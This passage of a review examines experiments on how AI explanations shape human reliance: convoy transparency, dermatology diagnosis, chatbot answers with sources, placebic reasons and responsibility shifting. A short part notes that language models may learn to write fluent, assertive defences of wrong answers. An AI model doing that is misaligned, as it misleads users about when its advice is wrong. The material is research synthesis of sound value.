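In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used eye movements to study which parts of the screen people attended to in the limited-information task. They concluded that people given no reasons were probably complacent, whereas people given the most detail were probably overwhelmed by "the amount and/or type of information". The eye-movement data did not settle whether the amount or the type was responsible.

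Another possibility, which the researchers do not test, is that the time stamp persuaded people to accept more wrong advice by making the agent seem better informed. A time stamp makes a message look more thorough, and the people who saw one trusted the agent most.

### When people can see the whole model

The convoy messages gave people a reason for a recommendation, but some designers go further and show how the model calculates its answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments on this approach, in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The models made identical predictions, but some participants could see the model's internal workings while others saw only its inputs and answer. The researchers also varied how many features of the apartment the model used.

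People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, which the researchers tentatively attributed to information overload.

This is better evidence than the time stamps that the amount of detail can do harm, because a weight in a formula isn't vague like a four-hour-old report. But attention may also explain the harm. Following a formula for how the model arrived at a price takes effort. A person busy with the arithmetic may never ask whether the model handles something odd about this apartment badly, which is the most useful question for catching a large mistake. Either way, understanding a model and noticing its errors turned out to be separate skills, and a display that taught people how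 the model worked made it harder for them to spot its errors.

### The "transparency paradox" is still a theory

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) tried to model overload mathematically. They focus on autonomy, a person's sense of control over a decision. They argue that reading an explanation makes people question their own reasoning ("the AI considered something I missed"), which uses up mental resources. In their model, when the load exceeds working memory, the sense of control falls until the person gives up on the system.

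In the model, the sense of control goes up and down at random around a trend, and the trend depends on how much information, I, the display shows:

trend = μ₀ − βI − γI²

Here μ₀ is the rate at which people recover when they have nothing to read, and β and γ set how quickly information wears them down. The trend is positive with little information and turns negative above some level. People disengage when their sense of control drops below a floor, which is lower for people with more working memory. Margondai and Mouloua work out that the best policy is to show information while the person feels in control and has a light load, and to withhold it once the person is depleted.

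They tested this policy with computer simulations, in which it beat showing everything and showing nothing. That result says little about people, because the model already contains the effect that it is meant to explain. The formula for decision quality is

quality = Q × I × exp(−bI²)

where Q and b are constants. This rises at first and then falls whatever the data say, with its peak at I = 1 ÷ √(2b). Given such a curve, a policy that shows a moderate amount will naturally do better than either extreme. Margondai and Mouloua base the curve on their reading of earlier experiments, so it can be no more reliable than that reading.

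The theory also fits the convoy results less well than its name suggests. It predicts that overloaded people will disengage, and Margondai and Mouloua propose measuring this partly by how much less often people accept the AI's recommendations. But in Experiment 1, the convoy operators given the most detail accepted more of the wrong recommendations than the reasons group and rejected slightly fewer of the right ones. They seem to have kept relying on the agent while checking its recommendations less. A version of the theory in which tired people defer to the AI might fit these results better, but it would need its own test.

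Margondai and Mouloua make testable predictions, for example that people with more working memory will keep using a very detailed system for longer. They suggest asking people to rate their sense of control every 30 seconds during a task and recording when they stop using the AI. Until someone runs such experiments, the transparency paradox is a hypothesis about why detail might harm decisions, without new evidence that it does.

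### Studies that find benefits without extra workload

Much of the human factors literature is more favourable to explanation. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, covered five studies that varied how much an agent showed its operator. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance and did not seem to affect response times or reported workload.

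Bhaskara also found evidence that too much detail made performance worse, but as of 2017 all of it came from Wright's group, so her review is not independent support for the convoy results. Other teams had, however, also found benefits from showing reasons. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness. Awareness improved when the display showed reasons and predicted outcomes, but the improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty. Findings on trust and usability were inconsistent between studies.

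*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis that brings together five articles by van de Merwe and colleagues, starts from a larger review of 17 experimental articles. In such experiments, people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise agents at work tend to understand the situation better and perform better when the agent is more transparent, with no added mental workload. The convoy operators had a very similar task. Results vary with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers build the extra information into the main display.

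The thesis then reports an experiment in which 34 ship navigators supervised a system that steers a ship autonomously to avoid collisions. Making the system's reasoning visible affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. The thesis treats transparency as an important condition for supervising such systems safely.

Before the experiment, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know when they apply the international rules for avoiding collisions. Five navigators then helped develop the display in workshops. Professional navigators who know the rules are also in a better position than students with 90 minutes of training to judge whether the system's reasoning makes sense. Both the design process and the users' expertise should make an explanation easier to use.

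### How both findings can be true

The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because the convoy experiments found both a benefit and a harm. In Experiment 1, reasons alone helped without measurably increasing time or workload, as the reviews would predict. The harm came when people also got a further detail that nobody had shown them how to use. A review that compares transparent with opaque displays will mostly pick up the benefit.

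The studies also measure different things. Workload questionnaires measure how a whole session felt, while the most worrying errors occur on the few occasions when the advice is wrong. In Experiment 1, people with time stamps reported the lowest workload of the three groups and accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as the reasons group. Low workload can mean that a display has made a task easier, or that people have stopped doing part of it. To tell which, researchers need to record how people respond to wrong advice, but many studies include too few wrong cases for them to learn much.

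These studies were small, so finding no significant increase in workload or decision time does not show that there was none. With 20 people in each group, the workload ratings in Experiment 1 are consistent with reasons raising workload by as much as nine points or lowering it by about eight. Time stamps could have added nearly three seconds to a decision that normally took under eight. Wright and colleagues designed their experiments to detect medium to large effects, so they could easily have missed a modest increase that recurs in every decision. The navigator study also found no effect on workload, but with 34 people it could have missed one too.

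Whether the extra information saves a person work probably matters more than its length. A reason that tells people where to look can save them a search, which may be why a list of weighted hazards did not raise workload in Experiment 2. A time stamp without a rule, or a formula that draws attention away from an odd apartment, adds work without saving any. Wright and colleagues did not measure this directly, but it would explain why counting levels of transparency has produced such mixed results.

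The harm from extra detail also depends on how much time people have. In the convoy experiments, the convoy stopped while people decided, which few workplaces allow. An explanation that adds a second or two to a decision does almost no harm when everything else waits, but it does more when there is a queue or a deadline. These experiments can't show how much more.

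## Experiments in which explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice

In the first convoy experiment, giving operators a short reason led them to accept wrong advice less often. But experiments on more everyday decisions have often found that people who see reasons accept more of both right and wrong advice, so they do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong. The convoy operators could check each reason against a message from their commander, whereas most participants in these other experiments had only their own judgement, often about something they knew little about.

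### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported the first widely cited result of this kind in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They noticed that earlier experiments had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the two working together.

When an AI is much more accurate than the person it advises, anything that makes the person accept more of its advice tends to raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. When the two are equally accurate, accepting all the advice does not raise accuracy, and to do better the person has to work out which advice to accept.

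Bansal and colleagues looked for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either is alone. They used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets, and gave only some participants explanations. Working with the AI produced some complementary performance, but explanations did not increase it. The explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

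Later reviews report similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

### Lay people and photographs of moles

The skin study by Xu and colleagues shows the size of the two effects most clearly. They randomly assigned each of the 623 lay participants to one of the four displays. Each participant judged 12 photographs twice, once with the AI's help and once without. The AI's diagnosis was right for ten of every 12 photographs, which is close to the model's real performance, so the averages are a fair guide to ordinary use.

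Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. A participant who accepted every AI diagnosis would have scored 83.3%. Most of the gain came from participants correctly recognising harmless moles.

The table shows how each display changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's answers without AI.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
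|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI's article on that version reports the two effects of text reasons as about 13% and 21%, which match the preprint's figures after rounding.

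The displays come in the same order in every column, so the ones that helped more when the AI was right also did more damage when it was wrong. Compared with the bare diagnosis, text reasons added 4.8 points on right advice and cost 6.5 points on wrong advice. At the AI's accuracy of 83.3%, the net effect is

0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 ≈ +2.9 points

and the break-even accuracy is 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, if the two effects stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes.

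With a break-even of 58%, text reasons look like an easy choice. By the same calculation, the bare diagnosis helps people only if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time, since it raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when the advice was wrong. So if an AI was accurate enough to be worth showing to these participants, adding text would raise their average accuracy.

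The case against text reasons therefore depends on how serious the errors are. In 100 decisions, text reasons would produce about four more right answers when the advice is right and one more error when it is wrong. The extra error would have to matter nearly four times as much as each extra right answer for the text to do net harm. Mistaking a melanoma for a mole could easily matter that much. The opposite mistake, as in the example of the irregular mole, mostly leads to a doctor's visit and some worry.

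The evidence is stronger for the extra harm than for the overall benefit. The additional loss from text on wrong advice was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, says in the MIT IMES summary that wrong advice hurt lay people more than right advice helped them. Their accuracy did fall more with wrong advice than it rose with right advice, but this is partly because they had more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. They were right about 70% of the time on their own, so right advice could correct at most 30 answers in every 100, while wrong advice could spoil 70. If their unaided accuracy was similar on the photographs with right and wrong advice, advice with text reasons produced roughly 44% of the possible gain and 30% of the possible loss. With the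 bare diagnosis, the shares were 28% and 21%. People were somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice than right advice, but text reasons made them more likely to follow both.

Participants were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists scored each one for correctness and informativeness. When the AI's diagnosis was right but the explanation scored low, people given text explanations were about 12 points more accurate than people given heat maps and nine points more accurate than people given similar images. When the diagnosis was wrong, text also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

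Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they answered incorrectly on both photographs that the AI got wrong. Deferential participants had been right on 65.8% of photographs without help, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may well be right, but some of the difference comes from their definition, because less skilled people are more likely to get two difficult photographs wrong even if they ignore the AI.

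### Physicians with a harder task

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average. The physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses, rather than choosing between two labels. The cases included Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the AI was right on about 79% of them.

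Without AI, the physicians gave the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and the AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on their accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their training and resisted the AI's errors.

This conclusion seems too strong, because the physicians had so few right answers to lose. A physician who gets one case in nine right alone will usually also be wrong on a case that the AI gets wrong. If he replaces his own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, he has overrelied on the AI, but his accuracy does not change. The three-answer format also let physicians list the AI's suggestion alongside their own ideas without choosing between them.

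Xu and colleagues gave the same cases to 320 medical students to test whether the difficulty of the task explained the result. Deference was more common among the students than among the physicians, and more common among people with less expertise in skin disease. This is better evidence that expertise protects people from deferring, since everyone faced the same task. But the definition of deference causes the same problem as before. A physician who knows more about skin disease is more likely to correctly answer at least one case that the AI got wrong, and so not be counted as deferential, even if they give the AI's advice as much weight as a student does.

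Text reasons raised physicians' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points, about eight fewer than the diagnosis alone. The MIT summary reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, but with about 38 physicians for each display, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Physicians who saw text did have a much better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 for physicians without AI. Among lay people who saw wrong advice, text had worsened this sense.

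### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis in both experiments. Some participants gave their own answer, then saw the diagnosis and answered again. Others saw the photograph and the diagnosis together, then reconsidered their answer after the diagnosis disappeared from the screen.

Final accuracy was almost the same for both orders, differing by half a point for lay people and two points for physicians. The order seemed to matter more for deference. Among lay people, the deferential share averaged 8.4 points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw text reasons. In the Columbia article, the lead author describes these physicians' deference as particularly strong. According to the abstract, seeing the AI first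 led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong.

The physician result is a tentative warning. The experiment split 153 physicians across four displays and two orders, leaving about 19 in each group, so an increase of 19 points amounts to three or four people. Still, the direction agrees with the reanalysis by Schoeffer and colleagues, in which people followed less advice if they had answered first. The physician result also limits how far the main result applies to clinics, because a physician's training may protect patients less if the software displays a diagnosis and a fluent paragraph before the physician has looked at the skin.

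### Chatbot answers, with and without sources

Chatbots rarely give an answer without supporting detail. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this detail in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They showed 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with one answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta.

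Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants did not know how many. Kim and colleagues prepared every answer in advance. They generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why an answer was correct, for both the right answer and the wrong one. For sources, they added three links cited by Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each participant saw every combination of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources.

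| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes spent when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so people usually found the wrong answer plausible to begin with. Much of the 78.2% therefore reflects mistaken beliefs they already held. The changes between rows better measure the effect of explanations and sources.

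Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Participants rated the justification equally good for right and wrong answers, at 5.5 out of 7. They wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation or sources, but about 28% when they saw an explanation.

Sources were more useful. They raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten, so they would help at any level of AI accuracy. People with sources also spent half a minute longer on wrong answers, perhaps because some of them were checking. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the links contradicted it.

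But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they went along with the wrong answer nearly two times in three. Kim and colleagues stress that their links were real and mostly accurate, whereas commercial chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not support the answer or do not exist.

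Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit. Acceptance of wrong answers went back up from 68.2% to 76.9%, and people were slightly less likely to click on the sources. Average accuracy is higher with sources alone if the AI is right on fewer than about 57% of questions, and higher with an added explanation if it is right more often. Kim and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 50% and note that real systems are much more accurate, so a company that looked only at average accuracy would probably show both sources and explanations.

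Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, but claimed that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's population. People still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues had not planned the contradictions, which appeared in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

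### Who loses when the advice is wrong

The averages combine people who had the right answer before they saw the advice with people who did not. Khanna, Wang and colleagues separated these two groups in *AI Transparency Paradox*. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 written cases each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, a student divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from an OpenAI model and then divided the points again. Students earned more for putting points on the right diagnosis. Some saw only the advice, and others also saw a sentence of clinical reasoning. The AI was right 73.4% of the time.

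Explanations raised accuracy, measured as the share of points assigned to the right diagnosis, from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right. They lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues give a net gain of 3.2 points, but the figures in their abstract do not produce it. The abstract has explanations adding 4.3 points when the AI is right and costing 4.6 when it is wrong, and at 73.4% accuracy that comes to

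0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ +1.9 points

The results section gives effects of 6.0 and 4.4 points, which do yield 3.2, and the raw averages of 6.3 and 4.9 yield 3.3. The figures in the results section are probably the ones to use. The break-even accuracy is about 44% by the raw averages and about 52% by the abstract's figures. Either way, explanations raised average accuracy with this AI.

The harm fell almost entirely on students who had started with the right diagnosis. On cases that the AI got wrong, these students had put 79.9% of their points on the right answer before seeing any advice. Advice alone lowered this share by 44 percentage points, to 35.7%, and advice with an explanation lowered it by another 14, to 21.3%. Students who had started with the wrong diagnosis had few points on the right answer to lose when the AI was wrong. When it was right, explanations raised their share from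 74.6% to 88.4%.

The introduction attributes the 14.4-point loss and the 13.8-point gain to students with uncertain first opinions. In the results, however, the loss is for students whose first opinions were right, and the gain is for those whose first opinions were wrong. These two numbers are therefore not enough to support the abstract's claim that uncertain people suffer most. They do show that explanations can lead people to abandon right answers, which is what relative self-reliance measures.

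Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the students must have believed the AI to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

belief after = b × a ÷ [b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − a) ÷ 4]

where b is the student's first belief in the recommended diagnosis and a is the AI's accuracy. The 4 is there because a wrong recommendation could fall on any of the four other diagnoses. A student with no idea would put 20 points on each diagnosis, and should move to 73 points on the one that the AI recommends. If the student moves to 88 instead, he or she has treated the AI as 88% accurate.

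Without explanations, students acted as if the AI were 83.9% accurate on the cases it got right and 75.8% accurate on the cases it got wrong. They gave the AI too much credit even without explanations, and explanations raised the figures to 88.2% and 79.2%. These increases, about four points on right advice and three on wrong advice, suggest that explanations made the AI seem more convincing by nearly the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

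### When wrong advice seems to do no extra harm

Mishra and colleagues recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the asking price in each of 16 real listings was reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that was right on 75% of the listings. Three car experts had determined the right answers. Half the participants saw a written explanation with the advice.

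People given explanations followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people without them. The two groups overrode wrong advice about equally often (37.7% and 40.0%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about three percentage points higher with explanations.

Mishra and colleagues caution that this does not mean people had become better at spotting errors. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The rates give a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.3 with or without explanations, so people could barely tell good advice from bad. Each person saw only four listings with wrong advice, and the data are consistent with explanations lowering the odds of overriding a wrong answer by as much as 31% or raising them by as much as 20%.

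Explanations helped here mainly because participants overrode the AI too often. They did so in 30.5% of all decisions, and they were more than twice as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. They would have been right 75% of the time by accepting every answer, but were right only 62% to 67% of the time, depending on the display. Anything that made them accept more of the AI's answers would therefore have improved their scores.

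A second change to the display caused clearer harm. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. They followed right advice more often (74.7%, against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, against 41.9%). The effect appeared when the two assessments agreed, and people seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation. But Mishra and colleagues had arranged the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right.

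### More persuasive text, and questions without an answer key

If explanations work by persuading people, more persuasive explanations should have a larger effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They prompted a language model to write neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations for its predictions, and compared these with predictions alone. They chose extremes to get the largest effects they could. They expected people to follow the AI more, and become less accurate, as the explanations became more persuasive.

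The explanations did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with the prediction alone, however persuasive they were. They did make people rely on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers had not planned these analyses as tests, so the results would need to be confirmed in another experiment.

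Many decisions in organisations have no answer key, and a plausible reason may have more influence on them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether to advance 48 real global health applications to the next round. Of these evaluators, 72 were staff or reviewers linked to the programme, and most of the rest were students. They worked alone, with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with both a recommendation and a rationale.

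People working alone passed 68% of the applications, while the AI recommended passing only 42%. Evaluators passed 62% when they saw only the AI's recommendations and 57% when they also saw its rationales. The effect of the rationales depended on the kind of criterion. When the AI rejected an application on a factual criterion, such as whether the product had at least reached the prototype stage, evaluators followed it about equally often with or without a rationale.

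Others were matters of opinion, such as whether the application was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. When the AI rejected an application on one of these, people working alone passed it 76% of the time. A recommendation without a rationale lowered this by 20 percentage points, and one with a rationale lowered it by 32. So the rationale had its extra effect on the judgements where evaluators had the least to check it against and disagreed most with the AI.

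This extra agreement is not necessarily overreliance, because nobody knows which applications deserved to pass. The evaluators may have been too lenient, and Lane and colleagues report that the programme had to reject more than half of the applications anyway. External judges rated the quality of the applications, but the two versions of the study describe the outcome differently. In the earlier working paper, evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendations chose better applications than those who also saw rationales and those who worked alone. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement.

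### Why the results differ

Four of these experiments report enough data to compare how explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice. The changes are in percentage points, relative to showing the same advice without an explanation.

| Experiment | AI accuracy | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
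| Xu and colleagues, lay people, text reasons | 83% | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% | +2.9 |
| Khanna and colleagues | 73% | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% | +3.3 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 75% | +4.7 | −2.3 | 33% | +2.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, explanation without sources | 50% | +11.0 | −4.6 | 29% | +3.2 |

The overall changes are almost identical, but this is a coincidence, because the AIs differed greatly in accuracy. If every AI had been right in 60% of cases and the effects had stayed the same, the gains would have ranged from 0.3 points in the skin experiment to 4.8 in the chatbot experiment.

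Task difficulty probably accounts for much of this range. Kim and colleagues picked questions that people usually get wrong, so there were many mistakes that explanations of right answers could correct and few right answers that explanations of wrong ones could change. Lay people did fairly well on the mole photographs without help, so wrong advice could change more of their right answers. An explanation will therefore look better in an experiment where participants know very little, even if it persuades them just as indiscriminately.

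Expertise did not have a consistent effect across these studies. Wrong advice did little harm to physicians in the skin study, for reasons that are unclear, but the reviewers and staff at MIT Solve responded to rationales much as students did. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a study of 76 dermatologists, explanations raised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching melanomas and clearing harmless moles, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Expertise may help mainly when the explanation refers to something the expert can look at and judge, such as a feature of the skin. Reviewers deciding whether an application is good enough have nothing equivalent to check.

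The form of the explanation also matters. A link sends people to evidence outside the system, while a language model's written explanation supports whatever answer it accompanies. But on questions from the US law school admission test, Cohen and colleagues found that written explanations increased both acceptance of right answers and recovery from wrong ones.

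## Why a plausible explanation persuades

In most of the experiments just described, people accepted more advice when it came with reasons, even when the advice was wrong. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the right remedy depends on which one is responsible. If long explanations impress people, designers should shorten them. If people overestimate the system's accuracy, telling them how accurate it is might help more.

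### Reasons as a sign of competence

When a system gives reasons, people may take that as a sign of competence, whatever the reasons are. If so, a reason with no content should persuade about as well as a real one. Researchers call such reasons placebic, after the placebo in medicine.

The idea comes from a 1978 paper by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people were more willing to accept weak excuses when the inconvenience was small, and Langer's group proposed that people consider a reason's content carefully only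 if something prompts them to.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described what the algorithm had calculated and how certain it was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as that the app was asking for personal details because the algorithm needed them.

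Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten people who saw empty explanations and four of the ten who saw real ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six with real ones. Real explanations still had some advantage, since the median rating of trust in the algorithm was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones.

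This is weak evidence, because a split as uneven as zero and four out of ten would turn up about 9% of the time even if explanations had no effect. The salad was also not clearly wrong advice, because the app presented it as the better choice for losing weight. And the empty explanation contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise.

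Other experiments found that explanations can make people trust or follow an AI less. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding explanations to a 97% accurate system lowered people's trust in it, and adding them to a 3% accurate system made no difference. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but bogus explanations of an AI's prediction. People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw none. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions, also reports less trust with full explanations than with none.

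Langer's condition may explain some of the disagreement. Many people have opinions about songs and are likely to look twice at a bad reason for disagreeing with them. Comparing responses may also make people look more closely. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a language model's response whatever explanation came with it. When they could compare several responses, they trusted those with explanations more, but false explanations lowered their trust.

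### Longer text and higher confidence

Long, fluent text may persuade people because it resembles what a knowledgeable person would write. If so, adding words should raise people's confidence in both right and wrong answers.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 Americans to rate how likely it was that a language model's answers to quiz questions were right, based only on the model's text. In each response, the model described itself as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave no reason, a short reason or a long one. The median length was nine words for responses without a reason, 24 to 34 for those with a short reason and 64 to 115 for those with a long one, depending on the model.

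People were more confident in answers that came with short reasons than in answers without reasons, and long reasons made them more confident still. But the reasons did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.57 without reasons and 0.54 with long reasons, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. In signal detection terms, length seems to have shifted people's criterion but not their discrimination, which stayed close to chance.

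Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read superficially and used length as a cue. However, the long responses also contained more reasons, so people may have responded to those rather than to length. Separating the two explanations would require testing responses that lengthen a short reason only by repeating it.

The participants could also make little use of the content. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A doctor reading a long note about a patient might well get more out of the extra detail. The experiment also measured confidence rather than decisions.

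Language models may write persuasive text partly because of how companies train them. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people comparing a model's answers during training tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones, so the model learns to produce more of them. Another suggestion is that once a model has stated an answer, the most likely text to follow is an assertive defence of it. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues did not test either idea, but the second would fit the reasons GPT-4V wrote for wrong diagnoses in the skin study.

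Fluent text might also mislead people about their own understanding. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that it is hard to tell understanding an explanation from merely reading a smooth one. The eight people who felt they understood the diet app after reading empty explanations are a small example.

### Overestimating the system's accuracy

Explanations may also persuade people that a system is right more often than it is. Given that belief, accepting more of the system's advice is sensible. If this causes overreliance, explanations should increase acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts, and should have much less effect on people who know the system's real accuracy.

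The medical students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues acted as if the AI were more accurate than it was, especially when they saw explanations. Steyvers and colleagues found similar overestimates among 122 people who read the explanations the models wrote by default. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60.

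This experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the overestimates. The choice of questions may have contributed. To cover the full range of model confidence, the researchers included more questions that the models were unsure about than a random sample would have. On the multiple-choice questions, the models were right only 50% to 55% of the time. Participants who judged the models by their usual performance would have overestimated their accuracy even without reading any explanations.

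*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) gives more direct evidence that explanations affect perceived accuracy. Participants used an image classifier and could see how well it did, but they still underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. The clear effect in this experiment was to lower people's estimates, and whether good explanations raise them above the true figure is a separate question.

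### Handing responsibility to the system

People tend to think more carefully about a decision when they expect to have to justify it. If an explanation makes an AI seem more like a colleague who made the decision, people may feel less responsible for the outcome and check the AI's work less.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied this along with trust. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI advised them, and about half also saw which features of the car had influenced its advice. The researchers had trained a model that was 98% accurate, then altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time.

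The researchers counted harmful switches, in which a person gave up a right first answer for the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, in which a person replaced a wrong first answer with the AI's right one. People made an average of one harmful switch and 0.6 helpful ones. After the 12 decisions, participants rated how clearly they could see the AI's reasoning (perceived transparency), how competent they thought it was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

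The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how perceived transparency was related to harmful switches, both directly and through the other two ratings. Each number in the table is the change in harmful switches, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived transparency.

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Calculation | Effect |
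|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility placed on the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 | +0.173 |

Matschak and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's reasoning helps people avoid its errors but also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible, and that these effects outweigh the benefit.

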